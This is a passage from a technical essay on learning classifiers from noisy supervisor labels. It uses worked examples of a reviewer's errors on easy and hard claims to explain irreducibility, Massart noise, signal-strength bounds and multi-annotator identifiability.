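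The equations fail even with the correct contamination rate. Under Reading A, 48 of the 500 accepted claims are false, so *c*₊ is 9.6%. The next table compares the accepted pile that this rate implies with the real one.

| Kind of claim (share accepted) | Accepted according to the equation | Actually accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 361.6 | 392 |
| 2% | 38.4 | 8 |
| 60% | 90.4 | 60 |
| 40% | 9.6 | 40 |

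No other single rate would fit all the claims either, since the rate is 2% for the easy ones and 40% for the hard ones. The method gives 2% because it relies on the easiest claims, as the search for anchor points does.

Blanchard and colleagues state that their theory covers random label noise but not noise that depends on the features, so this is a limit on the theory's scope rather than a mistake in it. Liu and colleagues likewise state that translating the theory into error rates requires the transition matrix to be the same for all items in each distribution.

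The method would do better if the learner's features contained less information about difficulty. Suppose Reading A is correct and the features show only whether a claim belongs to the two kinds that are always true or the two that are always false. The reviewer accepts 452 claims in the first group and 48 in the second. The smallest ratio is then 48/452 ≈ 0.106, which gives a contamination rate of exactly 9.6%. But grouping the kinds this way requires already knowing that Reading A is correct, because under Reading B the 98% kind belongs with the 40% kind.

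Blanchard and colleagues describe one setting, co-training, that has this property by design. A rough classifier labels items using one set of features, and the learner trains on a second set. If the two sets are independent within each class, the classifier's mistakes within a class can't depend on the learner's features, and the mixture equations hold. Human supervision will rarely meet this condition, because the features that make a claim hard for the reviewer, such as technical language or a long chain of reasoning, are usually also available to the learner.

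### When sound and flawed answers look alike

Irreducibility itself can fail when items are hard in the other sense, where the features don't determine the true label. Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 answers. 600 are clearly sound, and the other 400 are 200 sound answers and 200 flawed ones that look alike to the learner. The supervisor has extra information, perhaps from running the code in each answer, and labels all 1,000 correctly.

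Every flawed answer is a look-alike, and so are 200 of the 800 sound ones. The flawed distribution therefore makes up a quarter of the sound distribution:

κ(sound | flawed) = 0.25 / 1 = 0.25

Because the method counts this overlap as supervisor error, it estimates that 25% of the "sound" labels are wrong, although none are. The labels are consistent with both supervisor error and real overlap between the classes.

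| Explanation | Sound answers | Flawed answers | Supervisor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 600 plain, 200 look-alikes | 200 look-alikes | none |
| The irreducible solution | 600 plain | 400 look-alikes | accepts 200 flawed answers |

In this example, the learner loses little by choosing the wrong explanation, since any guess about a look-alike is right half the time. But if 300 of the look-alikes were sound and 100 flawed, it would be best to classify them all as sound, which would get 900 of the 1,000 answers right. The method would instead estimate that a third of the "sound" labels were wrong and classify every look-alike as flawed, getting only 700 right.

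Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give a general formula for the bias. If every rejected answer really is flawed, the estimated contamination of the accepted pile is

*c*₊ + (1 − *c*₊) · κ(sound | flawed)

With no real contamination, the estimate is the 25% above. If 10% of the accepted answers were flawed and their features were typical of flawed answers, the estimate would be 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5%.

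Similar violations occur outside oversight. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) give the example of measuring a radioactive source against background radiation. The background typically covers all the energies that the source emits, so no reading is certain to come from the source. Likewise, no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. People with some health conditions often don't report them, so nothing about a person guarantees a report. In all these cases, the usual estimators overestimate the share, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

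Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues show that the true share can still be recovered if someone knows how high the clean posterior gets on some set of items. In the first look-alike example, the rejected pile is a pure sample of flawed answers, and the maximal proportion of flawed answers among all 1,000 is 40%. If an expert can report that half of the look-alikes are flawed, the learner multiplies 40% by one half and gets the true share, 20%. The supervisor's labels alone can't provide the expert's figure, because under the irreducible solution all the look-alikes are flawed.

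Yao and colleagues try to reduce the bias without outside knowledge by moving a small set of items from one class to the other, so that the new classes are irreducible. This helps if the set is only a small part of the class it leaves. In the look-alike example, the only candidates are the 200 sound look-alikes, which are a quarter of the sound answers, and moving them leaves the estimate at 25%.

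### Irreducibility as a convention

Since the same labels have several explanations, one might ask why a learner should prefer the irreducible one. Blanchard and colleagues answer with a theorem. They consider rules that take the two observed piles and return the contamination rates and the clean distributions, and they ask for four properties:

- *Universality.* The rule gives an answer for any two piles with different distributions.
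- *Symmetry.* Swapping the piles swaps the answer.
- *Continuity.* A small change in the real contamination doesn't make the estimate jump.
- *Stability.* If the rule ever returns a pair of distributions as the clean ones, it still returns that pair after someone mixes a small amount of each into the other.

Only one rule has all four properties, and it always returns the mutually irreducible solution. The rule of trusting every label, for example, satisfies the first three but not the fourth. If a few flawed answers are labeled sound, it returns that contaminated set as the clean one. Blanchard and colleagues also note that giving up universality allows other rules, for instance by assuming that both classes follow normal distributions.

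A second theorem describes all the solutions of the mixture equations with total contamination below 1. For any two different observed distributions, exactly one solution is mutually irreducible. It has the highest total contamination of any solution and the greatest distance between the two clean classes. Blanchard and colleagues call this maximal denoising, because it attributes as much of the overlap as possible to wrong labels.

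In the look-alike example, the solutions put contamination of the "sound" labels anywhere from 0 to 25%, and the rule picks 25% when the true rate is 0. In the claims example, each contamination rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Under Reading A, even that maximum is too low, because the true rate of 9.6% doesn't satisfy the mixture equations. So the rule can overestimate the supervisor's mistakes when the features don't determine the answer, and underestimate them when the mistakes are concentrated on hard items.

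Two-class data also can never show that irreducibility is false, because an irreducible solution always exists. The data can't refute the mixture equations either, just as single labels couldn't refute the assumption of one error rate per class. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) describes related conditions in the literature as "post-hoc", meaning that the estimation algorithm doesn't use them and researchers invoke them afterwards to guarantee that the estimate is well defined.

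This is not a drawback in one use of irreducibility in particle physics. Colliders produce sprays of particles called jets, most of which start from either a quark or a gluon, but physicists have no precise definition of the two types in terms of the particles they detect. In *An operational definition of quark and gluon jets*, Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018) propose taking two samples with different mixtures of jets, subtracting as much of each from the other as possible, and calling the results "quark" and "gluon". The two categories are mutually irreducible by definition. *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) explains that these labels apply to whole distributions, not to individual jets.

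The convention suits jets because there is no prior fact that it could contradict. But a claim is true or false before the reviewer sees it, and an overseer usually needs a verdict on that claim. The four properties are reasonable requirements for a rule, but they don't guarantee that its answer is true. Universality is the hardest to justify for oversight because it requires a single answer even when several fit the labels. If the mixture equations hold, a more cautious learner could report the whole range of contamination rates that fit the labels, such as 0 to 25% for the look-alike answers.

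### More than two classes

*Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2019) extends the theory to any number of classes. It requires joint irreducibility: no mixture of some of the classes contains a positive share of any mixture of the others. If the number of kinds of item is finite, this again requires each class to have a kind of item that no other class contains. If the classes are bell curves with equal widths and different centres, they can be jointly irreducible even though any item could belong to any class.

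The condition on total contamination also becomes stricter. Each pile must come mostly from its own class, meaning that the learner can recover that class by subtracting small amounts of the other piles. Suppose there are three classes and each pile mixes two of them equally, with a different class missing from each pile. The mixing proportions then form an invertible matrix, but this subtraction doesn't recover the classes.

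Difficulty has the same effect with more than two classes as with two. If the features determine every true label, the classes don't overlap and are jointly irreducible, whatever mistakes the supervisor makes. But recovering the true labels also requires that the items given each label follow a mixture of the same class distributions, and they don't when the supervisor's mistakes are concentrated on the hard items of each class.

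### Assumptions that the data can contradict

Some recent work replaces irreducibility with assumptions that are easier to test. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) assume that two features are independent within a class. Among true claims, for instance, length might be unrelated to the number of sources cited. In a pile that also contains false claims, the two features will usually be correlated, because true and false claims differ in both. The learner subtracts varying amounts of one pile from the other until the correlation disappears, which should happen when only one class is left. This can identify the contamination rates even when the classes are not irreducible.

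Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, extend the idea to more classes. They point out that irreducibility concerns distributions nobody observes, whereas a learner can check on held-out data whether a recovered distribution has independent features. Failing this check is evidence against the recovered distribution, though passing it doesn't prove that the distribution is the true one.

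Zhang and colleagues give up universality by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is a weighted sum of chosen functions of the features. If those functions are bounded, the ratio can't get arbitrarily close to zero, so the classes can't be irreducible. The contamination rates are still identifiable under some further conditions, such as linearly independent features.

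All three papers keep the mixture equations, so none of them solves the problem of errors on hard items. Under Reading A, the learner would have to subtract about 2% of the rejected pile from the accepted one to remove the easy false claims and 67% to remove the hard ones, so no single amount removes both. A test of independence might detect this, because the correlation may not disappear at any amount. But the test wouldn't show whether the features were correlated within the class or the supervisor had made more mistakes on hard claims.

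## What can be learned when the supervisor is usually right on hard items

The reviewer errs on 40% of hard claims in Reading A and 2% in Reading C, but under both readings the best guess is that claims of the 60% kind are probably true and claims of the 40% kind are probably false. A learner that only has to pick a class therefore doesn't need the error rates, so it doesn't need anchor points or irreducibility either. It only needs to rule out Reading B, where the reviewer is usually wrong about hard claims.

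### Why the best guess survives

Menon and colleagues exclude Reading B by assuming that the error rate stays below one half on every item. The rate can vary between items in any way, but on each item the supervisor must be as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one. If *e*(*x*) is this rate, the equation that links the two posteriors becomes

*q*(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2*e*(*x*)) · (*p*(*x*) − ½)

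The factor 1 − 2*e*(*x*) is positive, so mistakes move the acceptance rate towards one half but never past it. This keeps *p* and *q* on the same side of one half, so the best classifier for predicting the supervisor's labels is also the best one for predicting the true labels.

If the reviewer marks a kind of claim true 60% of the time, the probability that such a claim is true could be anything from 60%, if the reviewer never errs, to 100%, if the reviewer errs 40% of the time. The best guess is "true" across this whole range. This holds whether or not the features determine the true label, so it covers both meanings of "hard".

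A real learner finds only an approximation to the best classifier. Its excess error is the difference between its error rate and the lowest one possible. Menon and colleagues prove that the excess error on the true labels is at most

1 / (1 − 2 × the highest error rate)

times the excess error on the supervisor's labels. Under Reading A the highest error rate is 40%, so the factor is 5.

The claims example reaches this limit. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects all 100 claims of the kind the reviewer labels correctly 60% of the time, and is right about everything else. On those 100 claims it disagrees with 60 of the reviewer's labels, while the best classifier disagrees with 40. Its excess error on the reviewer's labels is therefore 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but its true error is 10%, five times as high. A classifier can score close to the best classifier on the supervisor's labels and still make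 many more true errors. If the highest error rate were 49%, the factor would be 50 instead of five, although a second bound in the same paper is less sensitive to the highest rate if few items have it.

### How many labels it takes

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the standard name for this condition, Massart noise, and motivates it with items near the boundary between two classes, which human experts find hard to label. He also presents a theorem on how many labels are enough. The number is proportional to

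1 / (1 − 2*η*)²

where *η* is an upper limit on the error rate. Raising the limit from 2% to 40% multiplies the number by about 23.

The theorem also covers a supervisor who is trying to mislead the learner. On each item, this adversary can choose the label with probability *η*, and may leave it correct. If the adversary made the label wrong at every chance, the error rate would be *η* on every item, and with enough labels the correct classifier would disagree with fewer of them than any bad classifier would. Each label the adversary leaves correct instead reduces the correct classifier's disagreements by one and a bad classifier's by at most one. The correct classifier therefore still disagrees with fewer labels than any bad classifier does.

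So a supervisor who makes fewer mistakes on easy items does no harm here, unlike with the methods that estimate a single transition matrix.

The adversary in this theorem can't choose which items it gets a chance to mislabel. Diochnos gives an example where it can. By changing slightly more than half of the labels in some groups of items, the adversary makes the learner wrong about every item in those groups. Changing just over 10% of all labels can thus cause an error rate of 20%. The reviewer in Reading B has a similar effect without meaning to. The reviewer's mistakes on hard claims make up 12% of all labels but mislead the learner about 20% of the claims.

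### When the order of the items survives

Some uses of a classifier depend on the order of the items, such as sending the most doubtful claims to a second reader. A classifier can make the best guess on every item and still rank the items wrongly. Suppose 90% of claims on one subject are true, and the reviewer errs on 40% of true and false claims alike. The reviewer then accepts 58% of the claims. On another subject, 70% of claims are true and the reviewer errs on 5% of each kind, so the reviewer accepts 68%. Both acceptance rates are correctly above one half, but the rate is higher for the subject whose claims are less likely to be true.

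Menon and colleagues describe a kind of noise that preserves the order, which they call boundary-consistent. It has three conditions:

- Some score puts the items in the same order as their probability of being true.
- Both error rates depend only on this score. Neither falls as the score approaches the boundary between the classes, and neither rises as it moves away on the other side.
- The rate of rejecting true claims minus the rate of accepting false ones never increases as the score rises.

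If the two error rates also add up to less than one on every item, a claim that is more likely to be true always has a higher acceptance rate. Menon and colleagues think this is a reasonable model of human annotation, because people should make more mistakes on items that are intrinsically harder.

The example with the two subjects breaks the second condition, since the reviewer errs more on claims further from the boundary. The third condition matters when the mistakes are one-sided. Suppose a reviewer accepts every true claim. The reviewer also accepts half of the false claims among those with at most a 50% probability of being true, but none of the false claims among those with a higher probability. A claim with a 45% probability of being true then has an acceptance rate of 72.5%, while a claim with a 60% probability has an acceptance rate of only 60%.

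Reading A meets all three conditions if the score ranks the four kinds of claim by acceptance rate. But the model is less convincing when items that are hard in one sense are not hard in the other. A subtle bug may be certain given the code, and so far from the boundary, yet still be much harder for a reviewer to judge than code whose correctness is somewhat uncertain. The error rate would then be higher far from the boundary than closer to it, as in the example with the two subjects.

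Menon and colleagues tested the model on handwritten 6s and 7s. They removed the images closest to the boundary, then changed labels at random, more often near the boundary. The Isotron algorithm learned a score for each image and a rising curve that converts the score into the probability of a label, without being given the error rates. With 30% of the labels changed, Isotron classified 95.7% of new images correctly, compared with 94.5% for linear regression with a small penalty on large weights. With 45% changed, the figures were 80.9% and 68.7%. The best classifier is the same at both noise levels, but it becomes much harder to find from a limited number of labels as the error rate approaches one half.

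Labels taken from medical records can have errors in only one direction. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that researchers often count untested patients as healthy, so the labels contain missed cases but, if the tests are accurate, no false positives. If doctors decide whom to test using the risk factors that determine the disease, they miss a smaller share of cases as risk rises, so ranking patients by their probability of a positive label still ranks them by their risk of disease.

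The order can fail if doctors look for the wrong signs in some patients. Heart attacks, for example, may cause different symptoms in women and men. In simulations, Chang and colleagues gradually changed which features determined the disease in one group but kept the same rule for testing. As the mismatch grew, the gap between the two groups in how well a model ranked patients generally widened.

### Lenient supervisors

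As the supervisor becomes more lenient, the learner's best guesses can become wrong while it still ranks sound work above flawed work. In the table below, half of the hard work is sound and half is flawed, and the learner can tell the two kinds apart by their features but doesn't know which is which.

| Reviewer | Hard sound work accepted | Hard flawed work accepted | Order | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
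| Even-handed (Reading A) | 60% | 40% | right | right on both |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | right | wrong on flawed work |
| Very lenient | 55% | 60% | reversed | wrong on flawed work |

The lenient reviewer is right about 65% of the hard work, compared with 60% for the even-handed reviewer. But a learner that follows the lenient reviewer's majority verdict accepts all of the hard flawed work. A supervisor must be usually right on the hard flawed items, as well as on hard items overall. The lenient reviewer's rates are close to those of the experts in the EduPanel study.

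The lenient reviewer's labels are still useful because the two error rates, 10% and 60%, add up to less than 100%. As Diochnos notes, models of class-conditional noise usually allow one of the rates to be above 50% as long as their sum is below 100%. A learner that knew both rates could raise the threshold for accepting work from 50% to 75% and classify everything correctly. A learner that knew only the share of work that is sound could rank all the work by acceptance rate and accept that share from the top.

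Neither solution works for the very lenient reviewer, who accepts flawed work more often than sound work. This could happen if whoever produced the flawed work put more effort into making it look convincing. The reviewer rejects 45% of sound work and accepts 60% of flawed work, so the two error rates add up to more than 100%. Any threshold that admits the hard sound work also admits the hard flawed work.

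### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how well the supervisor's labels indicate the right class for a particular item. With two classes, the relative signal strength is

(*q*(*x*) − ½) / (*p*(*x*) − ½)

or 0 if this is negative. The numerator shows how clearly the supervisor's labels favour one class, and the denominator shows how clearly the true labels do. A value of 0 means that the majority verdict is misleading.

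| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Reading B | 0.96 | 0 |
| Reading C | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the 60% kind, Reading A gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. Under Reading B the denominator is −0.50, so the result is negative and counts as 0. Under Reading C the denominator is only 0.104, so labels on hard claims are as informative as labels on easy ones.

When the supervisor errs equally often on true and false claims, the signal strength is 1 − 2*e*(*x*). The earlier factor of 5 is 1 divided by a signal strength of 0.2. The measure also applies to one-sided mistakes. For the lenient reviewer, the signal strength is 0.8 on hard sound work and 0 on hard flawed work.

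With more classes, the calculation compares the most probable class with each of the others. Each comparison divides the most probable class's lead in the supervisor's labels by its lead in the true labels, and the signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. Suppose an item certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and the supervisor gives the three labels 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The second class leads the first by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the supervisor's labels and by 1 in the true labels, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio for the third class is 0.5, which is larger, so the signal strength is 0.3.

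More classes make the condition for correct best guesses easier to meet. If the features determine the true class, the right label only has to be more common than each wrong label. With ten classes, a learner with enough data could still guess correctly even if the supervisor were wrong almost 90% of the time, as long as the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when the features may leave the class uncertain, labeling mistakes are guaranteed to leave the best guesses unchanged only if the mistakes on each item are symmetric. The error rate may still differ between items. With two classes, this is the condition Menon and colleagues assume.

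### A limit for every method

Relative signal strength also leads to a limit on what any method can achieve. Suppose it is above some level *κ* on all but a share *ε* of the items. There are *K* classes, and the learner has *n* labels from the supervisor and nothing else. Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the average excess error of any method is at least

(*K* − 1)/*K* · *ε* + a term proportional to 1/(*κ*√*n*)

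They also give a guarantee for plain training, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its average excess error is at most

*ε* + a term roughly proportional to √*V*/(*κ*√*n*)

where *V* measures how flexible the model is. With unlimited labels, only the first terms remain. If there are two classes and the supervisor is usually wrong on 20% of the items, every method has a worst-case excess error of at least 10%, and plain training guarantees no more than 20%.

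The claims example shows where the 10% comes from. Readings A and B produce the same labels but have opposite answers for all 200 hard claims, so a method that gets a hard claim right under one reading gets it wrong under the other. Its mistakes across the two readings therefore add up to 200, and it must make at least 100 under one of them. Tossing a coin for each hard claim gives about 100 mistakes under each reading, while following the majority verdict gives none under Reading A and 200 under Reading B. Zhu and colleagues explain the gap between the two bounds in the same way. The coin would achieve the lower figure, but only if the learner knew which items to toss it for.

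*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) had already reached a similar conclusion using the overall amount of noise. Its lower bound on the worst-case error is proportional to the noise level, and plain training matches that bound up to a constant factor. Relative signal strength also accounts for where the mistakes are. Under Reading A, 9.6% of the labels are wrong, but with enough labels these mistakes don't make the best guesses worse.

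Plain training is "nearly optimal" only in a worst-case comparison, which gives Reading B as much weight as Reading A. Someone who thinks it is rare for supervisors to be wrong more often than right on hard items has a good reason to follow the majority, but that reason does not come from the theorem. The limit also applies only to methods that learn from the supervisor's labels alone, so a learner that also has some checked labels may do better.

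### Ignoring the noise in practice

Zhu and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, to turn each image into a list of features. They then fitted a linear classifier to the image labels in CIFAR-N, which came from human workers, and did nothing about the workers' mistakes.

In 2024 this method was the most accurate on five of the six label sets. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. On the worst labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, it came second with 95.7%, behind a more elaborate method with 96.3%.

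The high accuracy on the worst labels suggests that few of the mistakes mislead the learner. Zhu and colleagues estimated where the mistakes do mislead it by training one classifier on the official labels and another on the workers' labels, then comparing their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the workers' labels point to the wrong class on at most 4% of the images.

This doesn't mean workers are usually right about the other 96% of images. A linear classifier can't treat each image separately, so correct labels on similar images outweigh a mistake on one. The labels only have to favour the right class among images with similar features.

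Much of the accuracy also comes from DINOv2's features, which the competing methods didn't have. Zhu and colleagues say that accuracy depends on the quality of the features. An overseer whose model lacks such features for the task can't expect the same result.

Later results show how much the features matter. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that plain training of a whole network reaches 61.8% accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 49.7% on CIFAR-100N. A network flexible enough to learn its own features can also memorise individual mistakes.

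*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) followed this process on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, after flipping each label with 20% probability. The network first learned useful features, such as aeroplane wings, and became less likely to reproduce the wrong labels. Later it fit all of them by using meaningless background details.

Fixed features don't always prevent the problem. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) also used DINOv2 features, to sort images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. After they changed 40% of the labels at random, a linear classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the eight classes) fell from 62.2% to 40.9%. The best method designed for noisy labels reached 55.6%.

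In theory, random changes at this rate leave the best guesses unaffected, because the right label is still the most common one for each diagnosis. But only 239 of the 25,331 images show the rarest diagnosis, so most of the labels that name it are wrong after the changes. Theorems about overall accuracy with unlimited data are of little help in such a case. No single alternative was best throughout, since a different method did best when Li and Wang changed labels only to similar diagnoses.

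### When the model cannot fit every item

The guarantee for plain training assumes that the model can represent the best classifier for the supervisor's labels. A simpler model may have to fit some items less well to fit others better, and uneven error rates then change which items it fits well. Menon and colleagues calculate that each item counts in proportion to 1 − 2*e*(*x*), so under Reading A an easy claim counts nearly five times as much as a hard one.

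Suppose a simple model has to give the same answer to 100 hard claims that are all true and 30 easy claims that are all false. If it were trained on the true labels, it would answer "true" and make 30 mistakes. But the reviewer rejects 40 of the hard claims and about 29 of the easy ones, which gives 69 rejections and 61 acceptances. A model trained on the reviewer's labels therefore answers "false" and makes 100 mistakes, even though the reviewer is usually right about both kinds of claim.

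Menon and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that limits this damage for any model, however simple. If the supervisor's two error rates are equal on each item and below one half, a model trained on the supervisor's labels has an error rate at most 1 / (1 − 2 × the supervisor's highest error rate) times the lowest it could achieve. Here that factor is 5 and the fewest mistakes the model could make is 30, so the limit is 150 mistakes. If the model could fit the true labels perfectly, the limit is zero, and the uneven error rates do no harm.

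Even when the right classifier is among the candidates, finding it may take too much computation. Diochnos shows that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, even for rules that only require several features to be present together. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case. Algorithms that take a different approach can still learn such rules when the noise is random.

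For linear classifiers, he describes an efficient algorithm that works under Massart noise. It guarantees a classifier that disagrees with the supervisor's labels only slightly more often than the supervisor's highest error rate on any item. Under Reading A, this allows about 40% disagreement, but a perfect classifier would disagree with only 9.6% of the labels. The guarantee is therefore weakest when most items are easy and a few are very hard.

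### Decisions that need more than a best guess

Some decisions require more certainty than a best guess. Suppose accepting a false claim is nine times as costly as rejecting a true one. The learner should then accept a claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. Menon and colleagues show that a claim's probability of being true exceeds a threshold *t* exactly when its acceptance rate exceeds

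*t* + *e*(*x*) · (1 − 2*t*)

The error rate drops out of the formula only at *t* = ½. For *t* = 0.9, the acceptance rate must exceed 88.4% if the reviewer errs 2% of the time, and 58% if the reviewer errs 40% of the time. Claims accepted 60% of the time therefore pass under Reading A and fail under Reading C.

The same problem affects balanced error, which counts mistakes on rare and common classes equally, and the F-score, which measures how well a classifier finds the members of one class. Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier by these measures can change when the error rate varies between items. An overseer who cares about rare but serious flaws therefore needs to know how often the supervisor is wrong on hard items, just as one who needs high confidence does.

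## Several judges labelling the same item

When several reviewers judge the same item, the learner can see how often they agree. With only one label per item, it can't work out how often a reviewer is wrong on hard items. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per item can be enough to work out that item's error rates, even without anchor points and when error rates vary between items. However, hard items can violate the conditions that the proof requires.

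### Why it takes three labels

Suppose two reviewers with the same error rates judge every claim of one kind, and once we know whether a claim is true, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's any more likely. Liu and colleagues give two explanations that lead to almost identical decisions. The last row of the table shows what a third reviewer would add.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
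|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 70% | 80% |
| True claims that each reviewer rejects | 20% | 24.2% |
| False claims that each reviewer accepts | 20% | 7% |
| Both reviewers accept | 46% | 46% |
| Both reviewers reject | 22% | 22% |
| Three reviewers would all accept | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The three unknowns are the share of true claims and the two error rates. Two interchangeable reviewers supply only two independent numbers, such as how often both accept and how often both reject. A third reviewer supplies the missing number.

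With two classes, the solution is short. Let *d* = 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋, which is how much more often the reviewers accept true claims than false ones. Let *c* be the covariance of two reviewers' decisions (how often both accept, minus the square of the acceptance rate *q*), and let *t* be the matching three-way quantity, the average product of three reviewers' deviations from *q*. If the reviewers err independently,

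*c* = *p*(1 − *p*) · *d*² and *t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) · *d*³

Dividing *t* by *c* and rearranging gives

*d* = ±√((*t*/*c*)² + 4*c*)

and *p* and the error rates follow from *d*. Under Explanation 1, *c* is 0.0756 and *t*/*c* is −0.24, so *d* is either 0.6 or −0.6. The positive root gives back Explanation 1. The negative root is the mirror image, in which 30% of the claims are true and the reviewers are wrong about 80% of them. Agreement between reviewers can't determine the sign.

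The general result comes from a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Give each judge a table with one row per true class, showing how often the judge uses each label for that class. The table's Kruskal rank *r* is the largest number such that any *r* of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If *J* judges err independently and each of the *K* classes has positive probability, the tables and the class probabilities are identifiable, up to renaming the classes, whenever

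*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_J ≥ 2*K* + *J* − 1

Liu and colleagues call a label informative if its table has full rank, so that *r* = *K*. With two classes, this excludes only error rates that add up to exactly one. Three informative labels give 3*K* on the left of the condition and 2*K* + 2 on the right, so it holds for two or more classes. The judges don't have to be equally good. Medical statisticians have a similar result for repeated tests on the same patient, which *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* calls a "Rule of Three".

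In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show that a larger number of labels per item, 2*K* − 1, is necessary and sufficient. That is three for two classes but 19 for ten. The results differ because they don't assume full rank. They argue that full rank becomes harder to guarantee as classes are added, and that it is unclear what it requires of an annotator. Without full rank, one class's pattern of labels might be a mixture of the patterns for two other classes, and three labels may not be enough to tell the classes apart. By their result, a dataset with 1,000 classes needs 1,999 labels per image. They generate the extra labels from each item's nearest neighbours instead of collecting them.

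### What the theorem can settle about hard claims

Suppose three reviewers judge each of the 100 claims that a single reviewer accepts 60% of the time. If they err independently, the three readings predict these results.

| | All three accept | Two accept | One accepts | All three reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A (all true, 40% error rate) | 22 | 43 | 29 | 6 |
| Reading B (all false, 60% error rate) | 22 | 43 | 29 | 6 |
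| Reading C (60.4% true, 2% error rate) | 57 | 4 | 2 | 37 |

If Reading A or B is correct, the extra labels rule out Reading C, which single labels could not do no matter how many there were. If the reviewers were 98% accurate on these claims, they would nearly always agree with each other.

Readings A and B still give identical results. Kruskal's theorem requires both classes to have positive probability, but under these readings the features determine the true label, so one class has probability zero. *c* and *t* are then both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 60% acceptance rate more precise.

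If a hard kind of item includes both true and false claims, the theorem applies, but the recovered labels depend on the sign of *d*. Suppose half the claims are true and the reviewers are wrong about 60% of them. The learner can infer from their agreement that *d* is either 0.2 or −0.2. If it assumes that the two error rates add up to less than one, it chooses 0.2, infers a 40% error rate, and gets most of the claims wrong. That assumption is false for any items on which the supervisor errs more than half the time on both true and false claims. The learner would need checked labels from such items to choose the right sign.

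Independence can also fail within a kind of claim. Suppose Reading A is correct, and 40 of the 100 true claims use a technical term that misleads every reviewer but isn't among the learner's features. All the reviewers accept the same 60 claims and reject the other 40. Error-free reviewers would do the same if only 60 of the claims were true, so the learner would estimate the reviewers' error rate as zero.

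### Pooling easy and hard claims

A learner often has too few items of each kind to analyse each kind separately. The standard model for combining several annotators' labels, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, gives each annotator one transition matrix for all items and estimates the matrices together with the true labels. If items vary in difficulty, the annotators' mistakes coincide more often than the model allows, even if they judge each item independently.

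| | Reading A | If errors were independent | Reading B | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is wrong | 9.6% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Two are both wrong | 3.2% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Three are all wrong | 1.28% | 0.09% | 4.32% | 0.25% |

Under Reading A, for instance, two reviewers are both wrong about 0.04% of the easy claims and 16% of the hard ones, which comes to 3.2% of all claims.

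The model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it counts many shared mistakes as correct answers. Under either reading, it would estimate an error rate of 6.8% from three reviewers' decisions on all 1,000 claims, the same as the neighbour-based method. It would therefore be overconfident, especially about claims on which the reviewers split.

| Votes | Probability of "true" in the model | Actual share true, Reading A | Actual share true, Reading B |
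|---|---|---|---|
| Three accept | 99.96% | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| Two accept, one rejects | 93% | 69% | 54% |

With three interchangeable reviewers, the model fits three numbers with three unknowns. It fits them perfectly here, so the fit gives no sign that anything is wrong.

A majority vote avoids estimating error rates but makes the usual assumption that the majority is right. Under Reading A, one reviewer is wrong on 40% of the hard claims, a majority of three on 35.2% and a majority of nine on 26.7%. Under Reading B, the figures are 60%, 64.8% and 73.3%, so each additional pair of reviewers raises the error rate.

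Someone who measured only overall accuracy might miss this. With three reviewers, voting lowers the overall error rate under Reading B from 13.6% to 13.1%, because it removes nearly all the mistakes on easy claims. With nine reviewers, the rate rises to 14.7%.

### Models that allow for difficulty

Chew and colleagues describe two families of models that add item difficulty. One is GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", from 2009. In GLAD, the probability that annotator *i* labels item *j* correctly is

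1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵢ*β*ⱼ))

where *α*ᵢ is the annotator's ability and *β*ⱼ is a positive number that is smaller for harder items. As *β*ⱼ approaches zero, the probability approaches one half, but for an annotator with positive ability it never falls below that. GLAD therefore allows for Reading A and excludes Reading B, unless the annotators are bad at easy claims too.

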